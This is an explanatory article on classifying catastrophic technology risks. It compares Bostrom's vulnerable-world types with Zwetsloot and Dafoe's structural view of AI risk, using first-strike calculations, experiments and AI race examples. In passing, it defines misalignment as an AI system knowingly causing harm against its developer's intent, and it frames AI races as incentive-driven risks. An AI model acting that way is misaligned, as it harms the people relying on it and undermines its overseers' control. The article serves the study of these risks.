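# Type-2 vulnerabilities and structural AI risk: classifying risks by incentive or by cause

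## The two classifications and what they are for

Type-2 vulnerability and structural risk are two terms for dangers that arise from the incentives surrounding a technology. These dangers can lead to disaster even if nobody wants one and every machine works as intended. A state may attack first because it fears that its rival will, or millions of people may each burn a little more fuel because it is cheap. The first term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which sorts technological dangers largely by who would cause the harm and what they would gain from it. The second comes from Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), which argues that the usual division of risks from artificial intelligence (AI) into misuse and accidents is incomplete. The two categories overlap considerably but do not cover the same set of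 risks, and neither fully matches the categories now common in AI policy.

### Bostrom's urn and the vulnerable world

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or a mixed blessing. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has drawn many white and grey balls but no black one so far. He attributes this to luck, because he doesn't think past technology policy was especially careful. He admits that the comparison is crude, since real inventions come in a certain order, drawing one often brings out others, and researchers can sometimes guess a ball's colour before they draw it. Inventors also compete, so more than one person is drawing from the urn.

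Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Suppose instead that Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery were enough to make one. Secrecy would have failed, because other physicists would have had the same idea. Governments could have tried to confiscate glass and batteries, but probably only after several cities had been destroyed, and they would have needed informants and constant searches to enforce the ban. Bostrom's point is that fission turned out to be a grey ball but might have been a black one.

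The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. Stated more exactly, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This is his description of the world as it now is, and it has three features:

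1. Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose the act.
2. Limited global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, particularly where vital national security interests are involved.
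3. Diverse motives. Many people and states act largely for money, power, status or comfort, and a few (the "apocalyptic residual") would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" for the lack of any authority above states. Bostrom's condition is broader because it also includes the limits of control inside a country, where even well-run states fail to prevent every murder. He treats the condition as a matter of degree. Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, finds the definition somewhat problematic, because terms like "governance" and "diverse motivations" could have unclear meanings for life forms very different from humans. This matters little while the actors are human states and firms, but it would matter more if AI systems came to count among them, since the third feature assumes a recognisably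 human range of motives.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP that lasts for more than a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's population is over 1.2 billion people, and is more than double the share of humanity killed by the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War combined. By Bostrom's figures, the Great Depression cut world output by at most 15 per cent, and most of the loss was recovered within a few years.

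He sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when a danger would justify measures that many people would otherwise reject, such as much heavier surveillance or a world government, and he thinks something well short of extinction would be enough. A stricter version, the existential-risk vulnerable world hypothesis (x-VWH), concerns only existential catastrophe: the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or permanent damage to its potential for a valuable future. Two people can agree about who gains from a reckless action and still disagree about whether it amounts to a vulnerability, because one is using the 15 per cent threshold and the other existential catastrophe, so anyone sorting AI risks needs to say which threshold they are using. Many AI harms, such as fraud, meet neither threshold on any ordinary reading, however strong the incentives behind them.

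Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability, each with a scenario as its nickname:

- Type-1 ("easy nukes"): a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely.
- Type-2a ("safe first strike"): powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have incentives to do so.
- Type-2b ("worse global warming"): a great many actors have incentives to do slight damage that adds up to devastation.
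- Type-0 ("surprising strangelets", after a physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet): a technology carries a hidden risk, and its discovery leads by default to devastation that nobody intended.

Type-1 depends on people with very unusual values, since few would accept great harm to themselves to blow up a city, whereas Type-2 needs only ordinary motives. If only one in a million of the actors able to launch a nuclear first strike would choose to do it, a handful of actors with that ability would not be so alarming. The situation becomes alarming when an ordinary motive, such as forestalling an enemy's attack, favours launching. Bostrom brings AI into this part of the argument in a footnote, suggesting that a race to build machine superintelligence could become a real case of Type-2a.

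Bostrom regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable, on the available evidence, to be at all confident that it is false. Nielsen approves of treating it as open, because a question can have value before anyone knows the answer. He also sketches a rough converse, the "Friendly World Hypothesis" that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to develop capabilities that make its own end nearly inevitable, even under semi-anarchic conditions.

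The typology is useful whether or not one accepts the vulnerable world hypothesis. The hypothesis requires that devastation become extremely likely, but the definition of Type-2a requires only that powerful actors have the ability to cause it and an incentive to do so. A world with a Type-2a vulnerability could avoid devastation for a long time because other motives outweighed the incentive or because leaders stayed calm under pressure, but its inhabitants would still benefit from knowing what the incentive was.

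### Misuse, accidents and structure

People who work on AI policy mostly started by asking instead what went wrong. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, dividing risks into misuse and accidents had become a prevailing approach by early 2019. Misuse risk is the possibility that people use AI unethically. The clearest cases involve malicious intent, such as spreading deepfakes (realistic synthetic images, video or audio) to disrupt politics. Accident risk is the possibility that AI systems cause harm by behaving in unintended ways, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. The two categories lead to different remedies. People worried about misuse discuss restricting access to powerful systems and reviewing research before publication, while those worried about accidents try to make systems easier to understand and less likely to fail in unfamiliar circumstances.

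Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both labels tend to focus attention on the last step in a causal chain. To complement the labels, they proposed a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology shapes the environment and incentives people face when they make decisions, and how that environment shapes the technology in turn.

Researchers still sort risks by cause, but they have added categories. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts and published in February 2026, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its systemic risks are those that result from widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy, such as effects on jobs. The European Union's AI Act instead uses "systemic" for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah,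 Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-wrote, uses four areas. It keeps misuse and structural risks, and splits the old accident category roughly in two: misalignment, where an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and mistakes, where it does not know that its outputs will cause harm.

### Sorting a risk, and judging the sorting

When someone reads about an AI risk, for example in a policy paper or a company's risk register, how they classify it affects who deals with it and what they try. Suppose the risk is that companies cut short their safety tests because each expects its rivals to release first. Someone sorting by cause would probably call this an accident, since the eventual harm would come from a system behaving in a way that nobody intended, and would then look for better engineering. Someone sorting by incentive would note that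 a few powerful firms each gain by taking a risk whose harm falls largely on others, and would look for ways to change what the firms gain.

Races of this kind are hard to classify by cause, and so is gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation. Both can happen without a malicious actor or a malfunction. The central question is whether incentive-based categories handle these two cases better, and the answer depends on what "better" means.

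Software engineering researchers build many taxonomies and have studied how to evaluate them. Unterkalmsteiner and Abdeen (2023), in *A compendium and evaluation of taxonomy quality attributes*, reviewed 324 publications and identified seven attributes of a good taxonomy, including comprehensiveness, mutual exclusiveness and reliability. Kaplan, Kühn and colleagues (2022), in *Introducing an Evaluation Method for Taxonomies*, check a taxonomy's structure, then whether people can apply it, then whether it serves its purpose. Three standards drawn from this work matter most for classifying AI risks.

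One criterion is coverage, meaning whether the classification has a place for the cases that matter. Kaplan and colleagues measure completeness as the share of relevant features that at least one class captures. Their toy example is a taxonomy that classifies mugs by size, material and drink. A portable cup has four relevant features, but the taxonomy has no class for its closable lid, so completeness for that cup is 3/4. Lists of AI risks have larger gaps. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) built *The AI Risk Repository*, a database whose March 2026 version holds 1,725 risks from 74 documents. They found that existing frameworks covered on average 8 of its 24 subdomains, and that only 7 per cent included risks from interactions among multiple AI systems.

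A scheme can also cover a risk without usefully classifying it, by putting it in an "other" category. One of the taxonomies that Slattery and colleagues built records whether a human or an AI system caused a risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and when it occurred. For who caused the risk, 21 per cent of the coded risks went into "Other", which holds both unclear cases and those that arise from humans and AI systems interacting. Records of past incidents are of little help in finding what a scheme misses, at least for slow and cumulative harms. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, note that the companies that build and deploy AI may be unable to detect incidents with diffuse effects, and they leave open how to count the harm when one model spreads it across many people.

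Agreement is another standard: would two people, working separately, sort the same case alike? This is measurable. Kaplan and colleagues recommend giving several users the same objects and calculating how far their answers match, with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two people agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80 risks out of 100 and would agree on 50 by chance, kappa is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. On one common scale, that is moderate agreement, but researchers customarily require a value above 0.8. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally studied whether independent users can reliably sort new risks with their taxonomies. Bostrom did not test his categories this way, nor did Zwetsloot and Dafoe, so any judgment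 about agreement has to rest on close reading of the definitions and on worked cases.

Some disagreement about classification may be harmless. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI-related harm, hosts several taxonomies on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues defend this practice. Taxonomies can coexist because they answer different questions, whereas conflicting legal definitions cause friction because duties depend on them. For example, under the EU AI Act, the deadline for reporting a serious incident is 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the kind of harm. This defence justifies having several taxonomies, but it doesn't excuse confusion within one. If two careful people apply Bostrom's definitions to the same race and classify it as different types, either the definitions or the description of the race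 needs more work.

A policymaker most needs a risk's label to indicate a response that would work. Paul Ralph, cited by Unterkalmsteiner and Abdeen, proposed that a good taxonomy lets people infer relevant properties of a thing from its class and serves the purpose it was designed for. For a risk, the most relevant property is what would reduce it. Shah and colleagues define their risk areas on this basis. They separate misuse from misalignment because defending against a hostile user takes different measures from defending against a hostile AI system, and they accept that the resulting areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. Their structural category gives less guidance on how to respond. Structural risks often each need their own approach, along with new norms or institutions, and the paper leaves them out of scope. An AI developer therefore learns from the label mainly that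 the problem is hard to solve from inside the company.

Bostrom's types are meant to support more specific advice. He argues, for instance, that greater caution by one actor may not help much with a Type-2a vulnerability and would do almost nothing for Type-2b. He also argues that perfect policing within a state's borders would not stop that state from striking first.

The three standards conflict. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether categories can be mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive without becoming too coarse to be informative. A scheme with only two categories, "intended" and "unintended", would cover every case and might well score high on agreement. But it would put an AI race in the same category as a faulty brake sensor, which would be of little use to anyone trying to address the race.

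## Deciding whether a risk is Type-2a or Type-2b

Type-2a and Type-2b differ in who does the damage: powerful actors in the first, a great many minor ones in the second. Bostrom doesn't give a procedure for applying his definitions, but four questions, asked in order, settle most cases:

1. Can one actor devastate civilisation alone? A yes points towards Type-2a and a no towards Type-2b, though neither answer is enough by itself.
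2. Would the incentive move normally motivated actors in that position, or only rare ones with unusual aims? If only rare ones, the vulnerability is Type-1.
3. Would the actors still go ahead if they were well coordinated? If they would, and they are wrong about the danger, it is Type-0. If they would hold back, the harm comes from a failure to coordinate, and it is Type-2.
4. Is the total harm above the threshold for civilisational devastation? If not, the risk is not a vulnerability of any type, however bad the incentives are.

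Bostrom's model scenarios all pass the threshold, and the other questions separate them like this:

| Scenario | Can one actor do it alone? | Would ordinary motives be enough? | Would well-coordinated actors go ahead? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | No, but hundreds of unconnected attackers can | No | Not relevant | Type-1 |
| Safe first strike | Yes | Yes | No | Type-2a |
| Worse global warming | No | Yes | No | Type-2b |
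| Surprising strangelets | Yes | Yes | Yes, by mistake | Type-0 |

Classifying a risk requires asking about motives because destructive power doesn't separate Type-1 from Type-2. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, no single bomber could end civilisation, but hundreds of people would each destroy a city without coordinating. In his "moderately easy bio-doom" scenario, a semi-skilled team of five works for a year and releases an agent that kills billions. Both are Type-1 because hardly anyone would want to do either. Bostrom thinks the world might not quite count as vulnerable if the same team's year of work produced only one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, because most cities would probably survive.

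A rare motive can become more common over time. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković warns against treating the apocalyptic residual as a fixed list of people, and proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of it. His main illustration is a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, so this is more a suggestion than a finding. The warning still matters for classification because a Type-1 label depends on an assumption about how many people want destruction, and that number could differ between countries or decades.

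### Safe first strike

Bostrom's model case of Type-2a is a Cold War with less stable weapons. The real superpowers could have devastated civilisation, with arsenals that peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986. Nuclear strategists widely believe that the incentive to use them weakened by the mid-1960s, when both sides had a reasonably secure second strike, meaning they could retaliate even after being attacked. Before then, American war plans leaned much more towards pre-emptive attack in a crisis. Missile submarines did the most to secure the ability to retaliate, because hardly anyone thought an attacker could find and sink them all at once.

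The alternatives had drawbacks. For a while the United States kept nuclear bombers in the air around the clock, which was very expensive and made an accidental or unauthorised attack more likely. Hardened missile silos could protect one side's ability to retaliate, but building enough of them to do so would threaten the other side's ability to retaliate.

A simple calculation shows why retaliation matters so much. Its numbers are an illustration and not an estimate for any real conflict. Suppose that peace costs a state nothing, striking first costs it *f*, being struck first costs it *m*, and its rival will strike with probability *q*. Waiting then costs *qm* on average, while striking costs *f* for certain, so striking pays when

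$$qm > f, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad q > \frac{f}{m}$$

Let *m* be 100. If the rival's submarines would survive and retaliate, *f* might be 90, and a leader would need to be more than 90 per cent sure of an attack before striking made sense. If a first strike would destroy nearly all the rival's weapons, *f* might be 10, and a suspicion of just over 10 per cent would be enough. An ambiguous radar signal could produce that much suspicion in a leader who does not want war.

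The idea comes from Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, who called the threshold the "critical risk". He used the value *v* that a decision-maker places on each outcome:

$$\hat{q} = \frac{v_{\text{peace}} - v_{\text{strike first}}}{v_{\text{peace}} - v_{\text{struck first}}}$$

This becomes *f/m* when peace has a value of zero. Ellsberg applied it to a proposal to station slow, unprotected American missiles in Europe. Soviet planners could destroy most of these missiles without warning, so the missiles would barely make striking first worse for the Soviets. But they would do a lot of damage in an American first strike, which would make waiting worse. The Soviet critical risk would therefore fall, and weapons meant to deter an attack could make one more likely. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) didn't find the superpowers' forces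 unduly unstable at the time, but concluded that merely reducing their numbers might also make them less stable, because the type of weapon and where it was based mattered more than how many there were.

The simple threshold assumes that whoever decides to strike will strike first. If both sides might decide to strike at once, and each is equally likely to be faster, the threshold rises to 2*f*/(*f* + *m*), or about 18 per cent instead of 10 when *f* is a tenth of *m*. The simple threshold also treats *q* as fixed, when in practice each side's fear can increase the other's. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether this could happen between two rational players, with each becoming more likely to attack because of what the other fears. Ellsberg suggested that the effect is most significant when both sides' critical risks are low.

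Bostrom describes three technical changes that would have removed the calming effect of secure second strikes. Submarines might have been easy to track. Nuclear weapons might have been more fragile, so that one explosion destroyed other weapons over a much wider area. Missile launches might have been very hard to detect, so that the victim could not fire back before the warheads landed. Each change would have reduced the retaliation a first striker could expect, which would have lowered *f*. He also imagines new technology making land or physical resources so valuable that a nuclear attack brought large economic gains. If these gains outweighed the drawbacks of attacking, *f* would be negative, and a state would have reason to strike even if it did not fear being attacked.

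Real second-strike forces may have been less secure than most people thought. Long and Green (2015) argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that the United States developed a substantial ability to track submarines and mobile missiles during and after the Cold War. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who was confident of doing serious harm to the Soviet missile submarines at short notice. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, finds Long and Green's account carefully researched but expects critics to object to how often it uses words like "likely" and "could have". Lieber writes in *The New Era of Counterforce* that better sensors and more accurate weapons have since made hiding and hardening less reliable.

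If Long and Green are right, the actual Cold War was closer to "safe first strike" than Bostrom suggests by treating it as a counterfactual. His definition of a Type-2a vulnerability doesn't say how strong the incentive has to be, so two people could agree on every fact about 1983 and still disagree about whether it qualifies. They would do better to estimate *f/m* and say how low a figure they consider dangerous.

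Economists and psychologists have tested in the laboratory whether people strike first out of fear. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi, 2017) describes an earlier experiment in which two players each received 1,500 yen and could press a button. Whoever pressed first paid 100 yen, cost the other player 1,000 yen and removed their ability to hit back. Almost half of the participants pressed. When only one player had a working button, and so had nothing to fear, just one of 26 pressed it.

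In their own version, Mifune and his co-authors reduced the damage to 500 yen, which raised *f/m* from 0.1 to 0.2, and 19.3 per cent of 176 students pressed. This is the direction the calculation predicts, though the comparison is rough, since only about 30 per cent pressed in another run at the original stakes. Both players could press at once, so the higher threshold applies. That threshold was about 18 per cent at the original stakes, and more people than that pressed, so pressing gave the better average payoff. At the lower stakes the threshold was 33 per cent, and fewer people than that pressed, so waiting was better.

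Liu, Song and Li (2022), in *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior*, found that 56.5 per cent of participants attacked when both players could, and 32.4 per cent attacked a partner who couldn't. The instructions described the button as a way to protect one's money, which may have led some people to press it needlessly. When participants could instead press a button that disarmed both sides at a small, equal cost, only 13 per cent of those facing an armed partner attacked. In *War or Peace?*, which paired American, Chinese and Japanese players, most people who had attacked also switched to the defensive button, although 24 per cent of Japanese participants kept attacking when they faced a Chinese partner. Fear doesn't fully explain the attacks. Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016), in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, expected the most attacks against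 groups, but the rate was highest when a group of three faced one person.

How students behave when playing for a few dollars is weak evidence of how presidents would behave in a crisis. But the results support the distinction between Type-2a and Type-1, because many of the students lost their reason to attack once they had a safer way to protect themselves.

### Worse global warming

Global warming has the incentives of a Type-2b vulnerability, but Bostrom has to imagine a worse version for it to have the scale of one. He cites typical forecasts that, without significant action, temperatures will rise by 3 to 4.5°C between 2000 and 2100. In his scenario, the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases and warms by 15 or 20°C. Fossil fuels could also have been cheaper and more abundant, or clean energy more difficult. The warming might have stayed barely noticeable for a long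 time and then accelerated abruptly. He adds that geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) might also have to be infeasible.

No individual driver or farmer could devastate civilisation in this scenario, and none would need unusual motives to contribute. With good coordination they would emit less. So "worse global warming" is Type-2b. The warming in ordinary forecasts has the same pattern of incentives but falls below Bostrom's threshold. The phrase "Type-2b pattern of incentives" is useful for such smaller problems, because the pattern can be informative even where the full label is wrong.

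Bostrom concedes in a note that complex life might never have evolved on a planet so sensitive to carbon dioxide, and he offers a less remote example: chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals that damage the ozone layer and are also powerful greenhouse gases. Suppose industry had found far more uses for CFCs, and their effect on the climate had been dramatic but delayed. If nobody knew about the delayed effect, even perfectly coordinated producers would have carried on, which would make the case Type-0. It would become Type-2b once scientists discovered the danger, if producers still had reasons to continue. The same physical danger can therefore be Type-0 or Type-2b, depending on what people know.

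To see how much altruism might help with Type-2b, Bostrom imagines a harmful private act that almost anyone could do and that would save each person who did it a fraction of their annual income. If half the world's population did it, civilisation would be devastated. Few people would do it for no saving, but more would as the saving grew. Bostrom guesses that less than 1 per cent of income, or under $300 for someone who earns $30,000 a year, would be enough to tempt half of humanity.

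Suppose people resist a technology until their private gain from it reaches 1 per cent, and a great moral improvement doubles that threshold to 2 per cent. A technology offering a gain of 0.5 per cent was already safe, and one offering 5 per cent still leads to disaster. The improvement changes the outcome only for technologies whose private gain lies between 1 and 2 per cent.

The width of that band depends on which technologies are likely. For example, suppose the gain is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 100 per cent of income, so that it is as likely to fall between 0.1 and 1 per cent as between 1 and 10 per cent or between 10 and 100 per cent. Two-thirds of such technologies would lead to disaster before the improvement, and about 57 per cent would afterwards. Even doubling humanity's restraint would therefore prevent disaster for only about one technology in ten.

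Bostrom's guess about *X* may be too pessimistic. He bases it on how little most people give to global charity. But Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024), in *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action*, surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries and found that 69 per cent said they would contribute 1 per cent of their income to fight climate change. If people acted on such answers, fewer than a third would take the harmful act at *X* = 1 per cent, and there would be no disaster. However, respondents did not have to give the money, and SAFE (2024), a research institute in Frankfurt, notes that willingness was lower in countries with a high GDP per person. Still, as Bostrom points out, people might sacrifice more to avoid contributing to a harm than to do good.

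The true breaking point could well be, say, 3 per cent instead of 1. More technologies would then be safe to begin with, but doubling the breaking point would still help only where the gain was between 3 and 6 per cent. Bostrom's conclusion about the narrow band is therefore more certain than his estimate of where the band lies.

### When an apparent accident is Type-2a

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the sea. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations, which indicated that it would not, and the first nuclear test confirmed this in 1945. For the Castle Bravo test of 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The yield was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute.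 Bostrom's "Castle Bravissimo" is a hypothetical world in which a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and scientists overlooked this as easily as they overlooked the lithium reaction.

This looks like a pure accident, but Bostrom then changes the story slightly. Suppose the scientists had found a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere, and needed ten more years to find out whether it would happen. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would presumably have wanted everyone to wait. But they would have feared that Hitler wouldn't, and might have decided that a 1 per cent risk of ending life on Earth was better than a German monopoly on the bomb.

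In this version, the leaders know the odds that the explosion will destroy the world, and they go ahead because they can't rely on their rival to stop. Nobody wants that destruction, and a miscalculation is no longer the cause. Their test imposes a chance of death on billions of people who have no say in it, while the strategic benefit goes to one side. This is a risk externality, and Bostrom classifies the case as Type-2a with probabilistic harm. The race to superintelligence that he mentions could take the same form.

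The incentive depends on what the leaders believe about their rival, and those beliefs may be wrong. An account by Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, suggests that the physicist Werner Heisenberg discussed a runaway reaction with Hitler, and that the possibility may have reduced Hitler's interest in the bomb. If so, both sides might have preferred to wait without either knowing that the other did. The case would still be Type-2a, since better coordination would have revealed their shared preference.

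It is less clear how small a probability can be before the Type-2a label stops being useful. A single gamble with a 1 per cent chance of disaster will probably end well, but over 69 independent gambles of this kind, the chance of at least one disaster is just over half. Someone who applies the label to a probabilistic harm should therefore give the chance of harm per attempt and the number of attempts they expect.

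For Type-0, Bostrom requires that the disaster come from bad luck and not from a failure to coordinate. Well-coordinated actors would also have gone ahead, wrongly expecting a net benefit. In his "surprising strangelets" example, a collider experiment starts converting ordinary matter into "strange matter". Analyses give this a negligible chance, and Bostrom thinks a disaster would be far more likely to come from a hidden flaw in the analysis than from bad luck. Coordination problems may play a part even here. The people who allocate collider funding may care more about scientific curiosity, and less about safety, than the public that pays, and national prestige may push spending higher still.

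Whether coordinated actors "would have gone ahead" also depends on how much scrutiny they apply. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) suggests that physicists who argued that a collider was safe enough because the risk was small would meet much stronger resistance today. In *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025), 20 experts estimated the chance that arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger a collapse of the vacuum, assuming the vacuum is unstable enough to permit one. Eleven answered zero, but the mean was 18.8 per cent. The experts were considering machines like a particle accelerator with the radius of the Sun, so their answers are no reason to worry about existing colliders. But the spread shows that a well-coordinated world could reach opposite decisions depending on whether it followed the majority or the average.

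### Cases that fit badly

Bostrom describes a special case of Type-2a in which several regimes together reach the threshold by killing their own people. He supposes that rulers would do this if it helped them keep power or gain resources. Today it would usually backfire by provoking revolts and wrecking the economy, but an AI police force and robot workers could remove those restraints. He adds that the same technology would probably weaken the motive, since rulers could stay in power without mass killing and would have more wealth to share.

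Two of the four questions are hard to answer for this case. Only China and India have enough people for one regime to kill 15 per cent of humanity within its own borders, so most of the regimes could not devastate civilisation alone. The Type-2a label still makes sense because each regime is powerful and does enormous damage, whereas a Type-2b actor is individually insignificant. Bostrom doesn't say how many actors count as "a great many", but a reasonable check is whether stopping one would noticeably reduce the total damage.

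The question about coordination is harder to answer because it depends on who coordinates. If the rulers coordinated only with one another, they might still go ahead, since the victims are their subjects. They would hold back only if the people they planned to kill also had a say. The collider case was similarly ambiguous, since the answer could differ between the physicists and the public. Anyone who uses this question should say whose coordination they mean, and should normally include those who bear the harm.

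"Runaway mob" is an awkward case of Type-2b. A mob kills anyone it meets who refuses to join, and so it keeps growing. It is Type-2b because a great many people each decide whether to join. But each killing is a slight harm only in comparison with the devastation of civilisation, and the motive is unlike that of a driver who saves money on fuel. People join out of fear, which might also lead a state to strike first, so fear doesn't show that a risk is Type-2a. If the mob acquired leaders who could direct it as a single force, they would make the important decisions and Type-2a might fit better.

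### Common sorting errors

It is easy to misclassify a disaster as Type-0 because nobody intended it. An account that makes this mistake usually mentions a rival or a deadline that plays no part in the classification. If the actors would have waited for more tests had they trusted each other to wait, their good intentions don't make the disaster Type-0.

Another mistake is to treat the ability to do harm as an incentive to do it. Britain and France could each inflict terrible damage on the other with nuclear weapons, but neither has any reason to. A detailed description of an actor's weapons or computing power is therefore not enough to classify a risk as Type-2a. The analyst also needs to compare what the actor gets by acting with what it gets by waiting.

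If equipment that could make a pathogen becomes cheap, millions of people might own it, but the number of owners doesn't make the risk Type-2b. A quick check is to change "millions could make a pathogen" to "millions would make a pathogen." If the second statement is absurd, the danger comes from a few people with unusual aims, and the risk should be labelled Type-1.

Classifications also go wrong when they combine one party's ability to cause the harm with another party's incentive. In the case of global warming, drivers' emissions do the damage, while governments have reasons to leave the cost of cutting emissions to other countries. The governments' power here is the power to regulate, so their power and bad incentives don't make global warming Type-2a.

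People often skip checking whether a harm meets the threshold when the harm is widespread and annoying, such as spam. One sign of this mistake is a description full of words like "systemic" or "catastrophic" with no estimate of deaths or lost output.

Finally, a technology's type can change over time, though people sometimes treat it as permanent. Bostrom speaks of vulnerabilities opening and closing, and first-strike incentives during the Cold War changed with each new way to hide or find missiles. A label that was right for the bombers and exposed missiles of 1960 could be wrong for the submarines of 1970, so a classification is incomplete without a date or a stated level of technology.

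## Deciding whether a risk is structural, and how that differs from Type-2

An analyst applying Bostrom's types needs to know who could do the damage and what they would gain from it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe look earlier in the causal chain, at how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. Many risks are both Type-2 and structural, but some structural risks are not Type-2, and at least one kind of Type-2a risk fails the usual test for being structural.

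### Looking behind the last step

The misuse and accident labels draw attention to the last step before a harm, so the proposed remedies tend to address that step, such as ethical guidelines, punishment for culprits, and more cautious engineers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe don't object to these remedies, but they point out that the causal chain is often much longer, so policymakers who look only at its end miss earlier chances to intervene.

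Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate the point with the European railways of 1914. In one prominent account of the First World War's origins, the armies' mobilisation plans relied on interlocking train schedules, so governments had to decide quickly and could only mobilise fully or not at all. Many scholars also argue that the war resulted largely from defensive decisions and uncertainty. If this account is right, the railways helped cause and widen the war even though the trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians and political scientists still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the example works better as an illustration of the mechanism than as evidence that it has operated.

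The railway account combines two effects that an analyst should separate. The need for speed gave states an incentive to mobilise early, because a state that mobilised late might be at a disadvantage. The rigid schedules also meant that a leader who wanted a partial mobilisation as a warning couldn't order one. Bostrom's definition of Type-2a can cover the incentive if the possible harm is large enough, but none of his types is defined by a lack of options.

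### Effects in both directions

Zwetsloot and Dafoe first ask how AI could change political, social and economic conditions so that even competent, well-meaning people come under pressure to make costly or risky choices. They suggest asking whether a technology:

- makes defensive actions look like offensive ones, so that aggressive actors are harder to identify;
- produces capabilities that have both harmless and harmful uses and could spread easily;
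- increases uncertainty or misunderstanding;
- creates new trade-offs between private gain and public harm, or between a system's safety and its performance;
- makes competition seem more like a winner-take-all contest.

Some of their examples are economic. If AI gives large companies a growing cost advantage over small ones, markets could become monopolies. If it makes personal data easier to collect and sell, privacy could erode. Neither outcome requires a malfunction or an obvious abuse. AI systems also need not take part in the final harm. AI that helps states find each other's hidden missiles could frighten them into a war fought entirely with older weapons. An investigator who looked only for misbehaving AI systems would miss AI's role in causing that war.

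Conversely, existing conditions affect how people build and use AI. Career and market pressures, for instance, contributed to a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by operating at machine speed. Policymakers like Work already know that such weapons could cause serious accidents, so another report on the danger might not change their decision.

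For this second direction, an analyst can ask what the developers feared losing, whether better engineers alone would have prevented the harm, and whether anyone has the authority to change the pressure on all the competitors at once. Within a country, legislatures, regulators and courts can change that pressure, although regulators often lack the money and expertise. States have no common authority, so they are left with slower methods such as treaties.

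The two directions can reinforce each other. AI may make a competition seem winner-take-all, and the competitors may then build AI less carefully. Policy documents don't always cover both directions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent checks on leading AI companies, excludes from its risk list the structural risks that arise when AI systems reshape the systems, incentives and environments around them. This wording describes only AI's effect on its surroundings, so a reader could reasonably wonder whether competitive pressure on the audited company, which might show up as shortened safety tests, is also out of scope. The proposal suggests that transparency rules for companies could help people work out how to address structural risks, and it doesn't oppose auditing for them.

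### The single-actor test

The misuse and accident perspectives both assume that changing one agent's behaviour could make harm much less likely. The structural perspective assumes that in many situations such a change would leave the risk about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

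A risk is probably structural if making one actor more careful or better intentioned would not reduce it much. Shah and colleagues, including Dafoe, later used a similar test. They define structural risks as harms from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems that nobody could have prevented just by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment (roughly, whether it acts as its developer intends) or one system's safety controls.

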